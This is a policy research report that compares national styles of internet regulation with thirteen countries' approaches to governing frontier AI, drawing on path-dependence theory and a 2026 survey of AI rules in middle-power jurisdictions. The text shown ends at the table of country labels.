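# Do national styles of internet regulation predict how countries now govern frontier AI?

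## What were the five national styles of internet regulation?

Internet regulation consists of the laws, licences, technical standards and informal pressures that governments use to shape who can go online, what people can see there and which companies earn money from it. It developed country by country during the 1990s and 2000s, as governments pursued five different aims. Some wanted to be trading hubs for foreign firms and data. Some wanted to protect a national culture, and some wanted to spread access and speed up growth. Others cared most about building their own technology companies, or about keeping one global network under shared rules. This report uses thirteen countries to test whether those aims carried over into the rules governments are now writing for artificial intelligence.

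Most AI law is only a few years old, while the record of internet policy in many countries goes back to the 1990s. If the older record predicts the newer policy, it can indicate how a government will treat AI safety before that government has written much AI law. Political scientists have a reason to expect some continuity, which they call path dependence, because early choices tend to make similar later choices easier or more likely. O'Hara and Hall (2020), in *Four Internets*, also expected the regulation of data to determine much of AI's future, and rules on data are already part of internet regulation. But governments may treat the two industries differently, because the most advanced AI systems come from a handful of companies with very large data centres, whereas newcomers could join the early internet cheaply.

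### Four terms from AI policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies now may not in a year. One example is the newest version of a leading chat assistant, which can draft a letter, repair a computer program and explain a medical report. A spam filter is not frontier AI, however good it is, because it does only one job.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Asking an AI assistant for a recipe uses compute, usually in a distant data centre. A compute control is a government measure that restricts, conditions or allocates access to compute. It can reduce a buyer's access, as when a customs officer holds back AI chips because the exporter has no licence, or increase access, as when a ministry gives university laboratories free hours on a state-funded machine.

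Model licensing legally requires a developer to get official permission before releasing an AI model. Most countries regulate medicines this way. The manufacturer applies, the regulator examines the evidence, and sales can begin only after approval. Two similar duties are weaker because they don't require the developer to wait for approval. A registration duty requires the developer to enter the model in an official register, and a reporting duty requires the developer to tell the authorities about tests or accidents.

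### How national rules reached a global network

In 1995 Bavarian authorities raided the German offices of CompuServe, an American online service, and charged Felix Somm, the head of its German subsidiary. They acted because the company had not blocked sites, some of which carried child pornography and Nazi propaganda. CompuServe then cut off access to two hundred message boards for all its four million customers worldwide. A court convicted Somm in 1998, but the conviction was overturned a year later. In *Beyond Internet Universalism*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, Castro and Atkinson (2014) trace an international debate over whether domestic law should apply to a global network back to this case.

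Many people at the time thought that governments should not, or could not, control the internet. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. In 2000 US President Bill Clinton compared China's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jello to a wall. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, points out that Barlow's claim was about what governments ought to do, while Clinton's was about what they were able to do.

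Clinton was mistaken. China had by then begun work on the filtering system later known as the Great Firewall, at an estimated cost of $160 million over five years, according to *Moving Beyond Regulatory Mechanisms* (Hunt, 2014), a master's thesis at Portland State University. Democracies were building controls too. Hunt argues that policy makers had the means to regulate the internet all along, and took a hands-off approach in the early years because they lacked interest.

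Once governments took an interest in the internet, they came into conflict with each other. Castro and Atkinson say these conflicts are usually about which international body should handle an issue, whose courts have jurisdiction, how much say states should have compared with engineers and companies, and what the rules are for. The five styles concern the last of these.

### The five styles

An internet style is the main aim behind a country's internet rules, judged from evidence dated before the end of 2014. The definition is based on aims because the same type of rule can serve many of them. For example, a government may order a website blocked to protect religious feeling, shield a local competitor or silence an opponent, and the order will look much the same in each case.

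In the gateway style, the rules are meant to make the country a trusted hub for foreign firms, data and traffic. Typical tools are tax and investment incentives, predictable commercial law, limits on the liability of companies that host other people's content, and assurances that data can leave the country as easily as it came in. In the late 1990s, for example, Costa Rica's government worked with private companies to attract foreign investment in information technology, most notably from the American chip maker Intel. Hunt describes the hoped-for change of image as one from "banana republic" to "Silicon Valley South". This example shows the aim of the gateway style better than its tools, because attracting a chip maker is investment policy and only loosely internet regulation.

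Governments with a culturist style regulate the internet mainly to protect national language, religion, morals or culture. They rely on blocking orders, bans on insulting or obscene material, quotas for domestic content and subsidies for work in the national language. Thailand's Computer Crime Act of 2007 allowed the government to obtain court orders against online content, and between 2007 and 2011 it blocked more than 80,000 web addresses. About 75 per cent of them carried material that the authorities considered insulting to the monarchy, and almost all the rest carried pornography. Site owners inside the country had to take such material down, while internet providers blocked the foreign sites. Castro and Atkinson conclude that the motive was social and cultural, because nothing in the pattern favoured Thai producers of content. That rules out protectionism, but the motive may also have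 been political, since a law against insulting the crown limits what people can say about how their country is governed.

In the developmentalist style, governments write rules mainly to spread access and raise growth, and control is secondary. They use network-building targets, rural access schemes, cheap connections for schools and deals that bring in private or foreign capital. Indonesia in the 1990s had 1.3 telephones for every hundred people, against almost sixty in the United States. *The Asian NII Experience* (Lovelock, 1997), a survey of Asian plans for a "national information infrastructure", describes how the Indonesian government divided the state telephone company's territory into six areas and contracted private companies to build local networks there. The five-year plan called for five million new lines at a cost of $8.4 billion, two million of them from private partners. A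 further plan was to bring multimedia services, including the internet, to every district by 2001. Officials also worried about video from foreign sites and wanted the broadcasting bill to cover the internet, but the money and targets were for building lines.

In the neo-mercantilist style, governments write rules to build national technology firms and reduce dependence on foreign ones. The name comes from mercantilism, an older doctrine that states should use trade policy to strengthen their own producers against foreign rivals. Neo-mercantilist governments may buy from domestic suppliers, require local testing, set national technical standards, and order companies to store data inside the country. In 2011, Italy's representatives at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body for telecommunications, voted with those of China and France for a networking standard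 that suited their own hardware manufacturers. The standard was incompatible with one already developed by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the engineers' body that writes most internet protocols. Castro and Atkinson attribute a neo-mercantilist motive to the vote, though one vote does not establish a national style.

In the internationalist style, the rules are meant to keep one global network with shared standards and free flow of data across borders. States pursue this through trade agreements that protect data flows, support for common technical standards, and bodies in which companies and engineers take part alongside governments. The best known of these bodies, ICANN, coordinates domain names and other internet addresses. In 2012 Russia proposed moving the authority to allocate internet addresses from ICANN to the ITU, and several governments pressed for a larger ITU role in a renegotiated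 telecommunications treaty. By Hunt's count, the United States and 54 other countries refused to sign the resulting treaty. Canada, an internationalist state, was one of them. Its refusal was consistent with the style's aim of a unified network, because the states that refused thought a treaty that gave governments more power over the network would put that unity at risk.

### Where the labels come from

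Four of the five labels have a published source, Lyombe Eko's typology of internet regulation. Eko, a scholar of communication law, set it out in a 2001 journal article, expanded it in a 2008 encyclopedia entry and returned to it in the 2012 book *New Media, Old Regimes*. In Hunt's summary, the typology has seven national and regional models: neo-mercantilist, culturist, gateway, developmentalist, Euro-communitarian, Confucianist and Arab-Islamist. An eighth, international model consists of binding conventions, resolutions and declarations. Each of the seven reflects a "governmentality", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the habits of thought and techniques a government uses to shape the people it governs.

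Eko does not always use these terms as defined above. Eko's culturist model, which rests on protecting national culture and language, is nearly the same as the one described here. The developmentalist model is also close, though Eko's includes political development. But Hunt reports that Eko uses "neo-mercantilist" for regimes with libertarian economic principles, which is nearly the opposite of a state that builds up national firms.

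The gateway model probably differs too. Hunt remarks that Saudi Arabia could fit it, and Texas Tech University's *Selected Publications*, a list of Eko's work, includes a 2013 conference paper on the model's validity in North Africa during the Arab Spring. Those cases suggest that "gateway" means a checkpoint where the state inspects incoming traffic, not a hub meant to attract it. Eko's international model describes rules that states make together, whereas an internationalist style is an aim that a single state may have.

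The five styles are therefore working definitions. Most of the terms come from Eko, but their meanings are partly different here, so a country that Eko calls neo-mercantilist may not count as neo-mercantilist in this report.

### Other ways of sorting countries

Researchers have sorted national internet policies in several other ways, most of which did not start from aims. Lovelock grouped Asian states by how far the government had given up control of telecommunications. They ranged from China and Vietnam, where state firms still dominated the market, to the Philippines, which had full privatisation and competition. Malaysia and India mixed public and private. Indonesia and Thailand shared a group because both had liberalised somewhat while the state kept control, yet they illustrate two different styles above, the developmentalist and the culturist. The examples come from different decades,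 so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the degree of state control is separate from its purpose. Lovelock's scheme records only the degree. The developmentalist aim appears in the commentary, where Lovelock describes developing countries as trying to catch up before the information economy leaves them behind.

*Inventing E-Regulation in the US, EU and East Asia* (Venturelli, 2001) comes closer to classifying regulation by its aims. The paper finds three competing models in the United States: a libertarian one based on distrust of both the state and monopolies, a public interest one that uses regulation to make markets work, and a liberal market one that protects contracts and property. Three more compete in the European Union. One promotes a single market, one guarantees citizens the services they need to take part in public life, and one defends national culture through rules on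 content. East Asia has an older model of state-led industrial development and a newer one in which government and business continue to collaborate after liberalisation.

The European national-cultural model is good independent support for the culturist style. The older East Asian model supports the neo-mercantilist style because it combines protection of domestic industry, imported technology and export-led growth. Venturelli calls it a development model, as economists commonly do, but it differs from the developmentalist style in this report, which puts access and growth ahead of the supplier's nationality. Nothing in Venturelli's scheme corresponds to the gateway style.

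O'Hara and Hall describe four visions of the internet and name each after the place that promotes it. The Silicon Valley Open Internet is based on open standards and the free flow of information. In the DC Commercial Internet, data and networks are property that their owners may wall off. In the Brussels Bourgeois Internet, regulators enforce good behaviour, privacy and civility. In the Beijing Paternal Internet, the authorities use the network for social control in the name of a public good that they define. O'Hara and Hall add a "Moscow Spoiler", which exploits the network to spread distrust but offers no vision of its own.

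The Silicon Valley vision is close to the internationalist style. The Beijing vision is partly culturist in its concern for social harmony and partly neo-mercantilist in its close work with national technology giants. O'Hara and Hall do not give a separate vision to smaller or poorer states that mainly want investment or connections, but they acknowledge that other ideals exist and lack powerful backers.

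*Digital Empires* (2023), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, also concentrates on major powers. It distinguishes an American model that relies on markets, a Chinese model that relies on the state and a European model that starts from rights. The Chinese model has a neo-mercantilist side, and the American one has long included support for an open global network. The scheme suits a study of rivalry between great powers but is less helpful for studying a middle power that borrows from all three models.

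Ortiz Freuler sorts the tools. A "point of control" is a place in the network where someone can shape or stop the flow of information, such as a cable landing station or an app store, and the paper lists six things that a government can do about one:

- build a route around it, as Brazil did with a new cable to Europe that avoided American landing points;
- add a layer of software and rules that neutralises it, as India did with an open protocol for online shopping;
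- break it up by law, as the EU did when it made Apple accept apps from outside its own store;
- share out its governance, as the United States did when it gave up its formal authority over ICANN's work in 2016;
- capture it in secret, as the US National Security Agency did with cables and platforms;
- split off a local piece, as governments do when they require companies to keep data inside the country.

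None of these tools is exclusive to one style. Several would suit a neo-mercantilist, and ICANN's shared governance would suit an internationalist.

The table compares each scheme with the five working definitions. The matches are this report's own judgement and do not come from the schemes.

| Scheme | Close match | Partial or doubtful match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eko, as Hunt reports it | Culturist, developmentalist | Gateway, internationalist | Neo-mercantilist (same word, different meaning) |
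| Lovelock | None | Developmentalist | Gateway, culturist, neo-mercantilist, internationalist |
| Venturelli | Culturist, neo-mercantilist | Developmentalist, internationalist | Gateway |
| O'Hara and Hall | Internationalist | Culturist, neo-mercantilist | Gateway, developmentalist |
| Bradford | None | Neo-mercantilist, internationalist | Gateway, culturist, developmentalist |
| Ortiz Freuler | None | Neo-mercantilist, internationalist | Gateway, culturist, developmentalist |

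The culturist style has the strongest support, because two schemes arrived at it in different ways. The gateway style has the weakest, because only Eko uses the label, and probably to mean something else.

### States with several aims

The main weakness of the five styles is that they describe aims, and a state usually has several at once. O'Hara and Hall acknowledge this limit of their own scheme, since no government's actual policies reduce to a single viewpoint. Russia, for example, uses the internet aggressively abroad but also wants business and social stability at home, which call for other ideas. Hunt similarly objects to Eko's typology because France, its model culturist country, would also fit the Euro-communitarian group, and Saudi Arabia could fit either of two categories. Hunt instead compares countries on many dimensions, including regime type, development goals, institutions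 and interest groups, and arrives at six models (Cuban, Chinese, Russian, developmental, American and European). This describes each country more faithfully but makes a simple prediction harder to state, because anyone making one has to specify which of the many dimensions should carry over.

Some of the five styles are similar. Gateway and internationalist states both favour free flow across borders, but a gateway state wants the traffic to pass through its own territory and could do well in a divided world that needed a middleman. Developmentalist and neo-mercantilist states both want growth, but when foreign equipment is cheaper, a developmentalist state will buy it and a neo-mercantilist state may refuse.

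The culturist and neo-mercantilist styles are harder to separate, because both keep foreign products out. In 2013, French lawmakers proposed banning online retailers from offering free delivery on discounted books. Castro and Atkinson report that French policymakers regard independent bookshops as part of the country's cultural identity. They also report that the lawmakers acknowledged targeting online retailers, such as Amazon, that were undercutting French booksellers. The lawmakers had both cultural and commercial aims, and a reader could not tell from the bill's text which came first.

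Official reasons can also mislead. When Vietnam was deciding who should run its internet connection in the 1990s, the state telecommunications operator argued that it should control the link because security and cultural risks called for careful monitoring. The draft rules banned information out of keeping with the "traditions and moral values of the Vietnamese people". Judged by these stated reasons, Vietnam's approach was culturist. But Lovelock reports that observers thought the real obstacle was a quarrel over which state organisation would control access and collect the fees.

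Governments with different aims also used similar tools, so data rules alone would not distinguish many of their regulatory styles. According to figures that Ortiz Freuler cites, 80 per cent of a sample of 143 countries had an open model for data flows in 2000, but by 2022 the share had fallen to 22 per cent. Governments gave very different reasons for moving in the same direction. India cited growth, jobs, foreign surveillance and access for its police; the EU cited privacy and human rights; and the United States cited national security.

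The five styles have gaps as well as overlaps. None has the protection of individual rights as its main aim, although Venturelli, O'Hara and Hall, and Bradford all find a European model built largely on the rights of citizens or users. None has political control as its main aim either, although three of Hunt's six models are Cuban, Chinese and Russian. A state that puts privacy or the survival of its rulers first will therefore fall under whichever style matches its next most important aim.

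## Why might a country govern AI the way it governed the internet?

The five styles describe what governments wanted from their internet rules by the end of 2014, several years before most of them wrote any law on AI. Ministers and ruling parties change in that time, so if the old aims still shape policy, something must have preserved them. The theory of path dependence explains why a government might repeat its earlier approach, but some versions also explain why it might do the opposite, which makes the theory harder to test.

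### Path dependence

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) distinguishes two meanings of path dependence. In the broad meaning, what happened earlier affects what can happen later, in whatever direction, which amounts to little more than "history matters". In the narrow meaning, which Pierson takes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, a country that has started down a path finds it very hard to turn back. Levi compares this to climbing a tree, where a climber can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the one she began on.

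Pierson adopts the narrow meaning and explains it by increasing returns. Each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying on the path grow relative to those of the alternatives. A standard illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3 after one red draw and to 3/4 after two. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw changes the share of red by less than one percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, but the early draws largely decide it.

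So no one could have used the theory in 1990 to predict which internet style a country would adopt. The theory does suggest that a country with an established style will keep it, provided that its AI rules continue the process that produced its internet rules. A government that treats AI as a new subject, with new agencies and new laws, has started a new process, and its internet record may then be of little use in predicting how it will govern AI.

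The economist Brian Arthur described four sources of increasing returns in technologies. Pierson, following the economist Douglass North, applies them to institutions. A regulator illustrates all four. It is expensive to set up, and its staff get better at the work with practice. Companies and courts adapt their procedures to its rules. People who expect the regulator to survive invest in dealing with it, which helps it survive.

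Critics dispute some of the famous cases of harmful lock-in, such as the claim that the QWERTY keyboard beat superior layouts. Economists have also objected that such lock-in should be rare, because investors will back a better alternative once they see one. Pierson replies that these corrective pressures are weaker in politics. A bad regulator has no competitor ready to take its customers, and it is often unclear whether a policy has failed or why. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, declined to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". Governments can still change course when switching is easy. Britain moved to the metric system by law, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once.

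*Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) sets a stricter test. According to *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a blog post that quotes the article at length, Mahoney requires three things of a path-dependent process. Early events must matter much more than later ones. They must also be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain them. After them, the process must have a kind of inertia. The post's own example is the US Interstate highway programme, which favoured cars over trains in the 1950s and left the country with passenger rail that struggles to cover its costs.

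Mahoney's definition of path dependence requires the early events to be contingent, and national styles of internet regulation may not have been. Suppose a state welcomed foreign internet firms because it was small and depended on trade, and now welcomes foreign AI firms for the same reason. Its two policies match, but this is not path dependence, because the same condition produced both. Such a condition is a rival explanation even when a country's internet policy correctly predicts its AI policy.

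Mahoney also distinguishes two kinds of sequence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution forms and then reproduces itself for a long time. In a reactive sequence, each event causes the next, but later events need not resemble earlier ones.

Pierson and Mahoney both put most of the change at the beginning. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, object that scholars who believe in stable national models tend to understate change, or to treat every change as a small adjustment that keeps the old system going. They describe several ways institutions change gradually. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of their scheme, explains that in layering, new elements are attached to an existing institution and slowly alter its status and structure. In displacement, an existing but minor arrangement becomes dominant, as market liberalism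 did in some countries in the 1980s. In conversion, an old body or rule gets a new task.

If internet rules shape AI rules, they most likely do so through layering or conversion, because a government can add an AI clause to a content law or make a telecoms ministry responsible for AI. The original aim may not survive either process. It could carry over to AI rules through four channels, each of which would leave different evidence.

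### An existing regulator takes on AI

A government that needs to supervise AI can create a new agency or use one it already has. An existing agency has inspectors, legal powers and a register of companies, and a minister can usually give it a new task faster than parliament can create a new body. Its staff will then probably start with the procedures they know.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a clear case in South Korea of a regulator using an existing system to govern AI. The country's AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, but the financial supervisor's AI guidelines ask financial companies to report them through the system that already handled other financial incidents. The supervisor has authority over these companies, which are familiar with the system, but not over companies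 in other sectors. The guidelines are also voluntary and set no penalty for failing to report.

That is conversion of a financial body and isn't evidence about Korea's internet style. Evidence that an internet style carried over would be a law or decree that gives AI duties to a body that ran internet policy before 2015, followed by signs that the body applies its old methods to AI, such as the same licence forms or blocking orders. If a telecoms ministry receives the AI portfolio but hires new staff and does something unrelated, little more than the ministry's name has carried over.

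### Drafters reuse old laws

Drafting a law from scratch is slow, and it is risky because nobody knows how courts will interpret new wording. Officials therefore borrow definitions, procedures and penalties from existing laws, as China did when it reused internet licensing for AI services. In 2026, India amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content, to cover AI-generated material. If that material involves an offence that another statute requires to be reported, the intermediary must tell the authorities, and it can lose its legal protection if it fails to act. As one would expect of an internet rule, the duty falls on the platform rather than the company that built the model.

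Laws borrowed to govern AI also keep their old reporting triggers. Schwab and colleagues point out that a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, because the older laws were written to catch those events. Drafters can adapt the trigger. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, kept its usual reporting route but told firms to file a report when suspicion arises through generative AI or deepfakes.

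A researcher can check this channel by comparing texts. Shared wording, explicit cross-references and drafting records are good evidence, and they are easier to obtain than evidence of motives. Of the 101 legal and policy documents that Schwab and colleagues compiled, 36 name another document in the set, and five of these refer to the UK's Online Safety Act. But the Act dates from 2023, so these references do not connect British AI policy to a style of internet regulation fixed by the end of 2014 unless someone traces the Act's own origins.

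A country must also base its AI law on its own earlier rules. Lawmakers often copy foreign laws instead, which breaks the link between a country's internet record and its AI law. Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and one expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted described the government's current text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act.

### Firms defend the rules that favour them

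Rules benefit some groups, which then have money and a reason to defend those rules. Pierson cites North's point that people invest in becoming good at whatever institutions reward, even piracy. For example, a rule that companies must store data inside the country creates a domestic data-centre industry. When the government starts to regulate AI, that industry is likely to ask for a rule that models must also run on domestic machines.

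Lobbies also last. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that share, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. Organising takes the most effort at the start, and people join groups they expect others to join. Groups with political authority can also change the rules to increase their own power, which can turn a small early advantage into a large one.

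To show that this lobbying channel operates for AI, a researcher would have to identify a firm or association that gained from a particular internet rule, then show that it lobbied on the AI rule and that the text moved in its direction. Lobbying registers, consultation responses and successive drafts could supply this evidence, but a finished statute could not. Pierson's evidence concerns politics in general, so the channel has good theory behind it but no AI cases yet. It could also fail, because a company that profited from protection against foreign websites may now depend on a foreign AI model and oppose similar protection for AI.

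### Officials draw lessons from the internet

Most ministers cannot judge a new technology on its technical merits, so they reason by comparison. Pierson describes how people in complicated settings rely on "mental maps." They take in information that fits the map and tend to filter out the rest. An official who believes that light rules made the country's internet economy grow may assume they will do the same for AI and overlook evidence to the contrary.

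Charles Mok, a Stanford University researcher who has long taken part in internet governance, writes in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, 2026) that policymakers at first worried about repeating the "mistakes" of the internet, when they acted late and let large technology companies get away with too much. Mok quotes no officials, so this is an informed impression rather than a record of what governments thought.

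Other parts of the article count against the channel. Mok remarks that people in AI governance mostly know little about internet governance and that many have never heard of ICANN, and people can't apply lessons they never learned. Mok also thinks people associate "internet sovereignty" with shutdowns and a divided network, whereas most countries regard AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures. A government could therefore defend a single global internet and still want its own AI model without seeing a contradiction.

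The best evidence that a country's internet experience shaped its AI policy would be speeches, white papers and minutes in which officials cite that experience before they settle on the policy. Later statements are weaker evidence, because a minister who has already decided can always find a precedent.

### When a country does the opposite

Mok describes a lesson drawn from regret. A government that let platforms grow under light rules and came to dislike the result might decide to regulate AI early and strictly. Its internet policy would then have led it to take the opposite approach to AI. This reactive channel corresponds to Mahoney's reactive sequences and to the broad meaning of path dependence that Pierson sets aside. Pierson notes that, in this broad sense, an early policy can matter because of the backlash it causes.

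Regret over the old rules can also start outside government, when a lobby defends them so successfully that voters or rival industries demand different ones. But regret may fade before it becomes law. In Mok's account, the early worry about acting late gave way to a race for competitiveness after the Trump administration went "all in" on AI.

Countries do react against their earlier internet rules, but a theory that allows for both repetition and reaction can't predict AI policy, because any result would fit it. If a country with strict internet rules writes strict AI rules, an advocate of the theory can say that the country repeated itself, and if it writes loose ones, that it reacted.

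Suppose that half of all countries would write strict AI rules whatever their history, so an observer with no theory would give any one of them a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If a theory puts a particular country's chance at 80 per cent and the country does write strict rules, the evidence favours the theory by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. If the country does not, the evidence counts against the theory by 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. But if a theory says that a country is equally likely to repeat its approach to the internet or reverse it, the predicted chance of strict rules is also 50 per cent, so neither outcome is evidence for or against the theory.

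The difficulty is greater with five styles because most of them have no obvious opposite. A gateway state that regrets its dependence on foreign firms could develop its own, shield its culture from foreign products, or join other states in writing shared rules. An observer could describe any of these as a reaction.

The remedy is to predict in advance whether a country will repeat its internet approach or reverse it. Repetition is the sensible default, because the narrow version of path dependence predicts it and three of the four channels mainly push that way. Predicting a reversal is legitimate only if officials stated their regret before the AI rule existed, and were specific enough to show which way they would turn. Even then, a reversal would show that the internet years mattered, but it would count against using internet styles to forecast AI rules, because someone who knew only the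 country's style would have guessed wrong.

### AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

The broadest evidence on what AI rules have inherited from earlier rules comes from the same survey by Schwab and colleagues, a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that matter to how AI is used and regulated but host no developer of frontier models. They are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models there, but the estimated training compute of both companies' models is below the survey's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

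Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or responded to risks specific to such systems. They split each document into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who had the duty, what it required and whether it was binding. An AI model proposed much of the coding, and a researcher checked every entry against the source. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. When a complete search found nothing, the team recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries with no rule from those nobody had examined. The team recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences across four areas of governance.

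| Area | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society | Public authorities bear 46 per cent of the duties; fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Duties to test a model or check claims about it | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law; 90 involve self-assessment |
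| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways to notice a breach | 127 prohibitions, 90 on uses of AI and only 24 on capabilities; 56 per cent are silent on who would notice a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions, of which three state both a deadline and a penalty |

Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area, counting France and Germany, which get some of theirs from EU law. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Only the EU and South Korea have binding risk-assessment duties that apply across the economy and cover the companies that build models.

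Countries' AI rules vary as much in structure as in legal force. South Korea has one general AI statute with a decree under it, while France and Germany take their binding rules from the EU. Britain and Australia have no general statute and spread AI governance over many documents. Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have binding rules only in particular fields, Kenya has a strategy and a pending bill, and Chile and Nigeria have only a bill. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the twenty jurisdictions agree on little beyond which subjects to address.

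Countries generally rely on existing bodies to govern AI. The documents name 144 governance bodies, of which governments created only 31 specifically for AI. The other 113, nearly four in five, are older. Of these, 84 (58 per cent of the total) have since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI without one. Ministries and departments are the largest group, with 53, followed by sectoral regulators, with 33. Only nine bodies are dedicated AI regulators.

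The older bodies also have most of the enforcement power. Nearly half of the 144 can enforce rules, but only four of the 31 AI bodies can, and one of those four is only proposed in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have set up an institute or office to evaluate AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

### Old institutions and old aims

The figure of four in five shows that governments reuse existing bodies, as the regulator channel requires, but it does not prove that countries govern AI as they governed the internet. Most of these bodies may have had nothing to do with the internet. Schwab and colleagues do not count internet regulators separately, and their examples include central banks, courts, health agencies and police forces. Among provisions that apply to a single sector, 21 cover financial services and 17 cover digital services.

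It is also unclear whether four in five is high, because there is no baseline for comparison. Existing ministries take on most new subjects, so a survey of rules on drones or gene editing might find a similar proportion of older bodies. Schwab and colleagues suggest that reliance on existing institutions fits the pattern of AI rules they found, and offer this as a hypothesis for later research.

Even if the body governing AI is confirmed to be the country's internet regulator, it could be pursuing a new aim. A body that once blocked websites to protect public morals could use the same powers over AI to favour a domestic company, without changing its name or legal basis. A new AI agency could also pursue an old national aim from the start. In the Emirates, the only binding provisions in the survey come from data protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone for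 finance. Schwab and colleagues note that a reader would expect a financial hub's provisions to come from financial regulation instead. To learn a regulator's aims, a researcher has to look at whom it investigates, which applicants it refuses and where it spends its budget.

The survey cannot show how countries govern AI in practice, because it records only what documents require. The two can differ a great deal. Japan has no binding AI provisions in the survey, yet an expert there told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance risks losing its licence.

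The survey also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the frontier models, and it excludes defence and national security for every jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, not at random, and warn against generalising from them. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so well.

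For the five styles, the survey's most serious omission is economic policy. It covers only rules meant to reduce risk, and omits access to compute, skills, local-language AI and industrial strategy. A government that wants to attract foreign firms, build national ones or protect its language would be most likely to show it in those policies.

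## What would each style predict, and how can the prediction be checked?

Anyone who writes a prediction after seeing the result can make it fit. The country labels, predictions and scoring rules therefore appear before the discussion of any country's AI policy. All three are this report's judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and rescore the countries.

### The same questions for every country

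In *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, George and Bennett advise researchers to ask the same general questions about every case and to study only the aspects relevant to the theory. They contrast two books with many contributors. In Robert Dahl's 1966 volume on political opposition in Western democracies, each specialist worked separately, so Dahl had to combine dissimilar findings at the end. For their 1991 edited study of arms control treaties in the US Senate, Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell held every contributor to shared guidelines.

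For each of the thirteen countries, the questions are:

- What does the national AI strategy spend most on, and who benefits?
- Which compute controls does the government use?
- Does the country license AI models, and what does a licence depend on?
- Does an institution, law or group connect these policies to the country's internet policy before 2015?

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses a country's whole portfolio of official documents, frozen at a stated date, because an evaluator could otherwise pick the most favourable one. This report freezes the AI portfolio in late 2026 and accepts evidence of a country's internet style only from before the end of 2014. Only national measures count, which excludes the laws of American states and of Dubai's free zones. Because France's binding AI law comes from the EU, an EU measure can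 earn France a half-hit at most, unless records show that the French government pressed for it.

### Thirteen countries and their labels

| Country | Label | Second-best label | Status | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Gateway | Culturist | Contestable | It blocked listed websites from early on |
| United Arab Emirates | Gateway | Culturist | Highly contestable | Its internet policy resembled Saudi Arabia's in some ways |
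| France | Culturist | Neo-mercantilist | Contestable | Its cultural rules also protected French businesses |
| Vietnam | Culturist | Neo-mercantilist | Contestable | State firms dominated the market |
| Saudi Arabia | Culturist | Developmentalist | Firm | None serious; the second label is there by elimination |
| India | Developmentalist | Neo-mercantilist | Contestable | It required local testing of electronics |
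| Malaysia | Developmentalist | Gateway | Highly contestable | Its promise not to filter also suited foreign investors |
| Brazil | Developmentalist | Neo-mercantilist | Highly contestable | Its president proposed compulsory local data storage |
| China | Neo-mercantilist | Culturist | Contestable | Its filters also served political control |
| South Korea | Neo-mercantilist | Developmentalist | Contestable | Its planning served access as well as industry |
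| United States | Internationalist | Neo-mercantilist | Firm | An open network favoured American firms |
| United Kingdom | Internationalist | Culturist | Firm | It pressed internet providers to filter pornography |
| Japan | Internationalist | Neo-mercantilist | Highly contestable | Little early evidence separates it from South Korea |

Ten of the thirteen labels are contestable, including both gateway labels, for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2003), a book on the internet under authoritarian rule, discusses Singapore in the same chapter as Vietnam and Burma, and the Emirates with Saudi Arabia and Egypt in a chapter called "Technology and Tradition". Singapore's censorship was also publicly known. Nieman Reports, an American journalism magazine, traces the country's blocking of websites to a 1992 government study.

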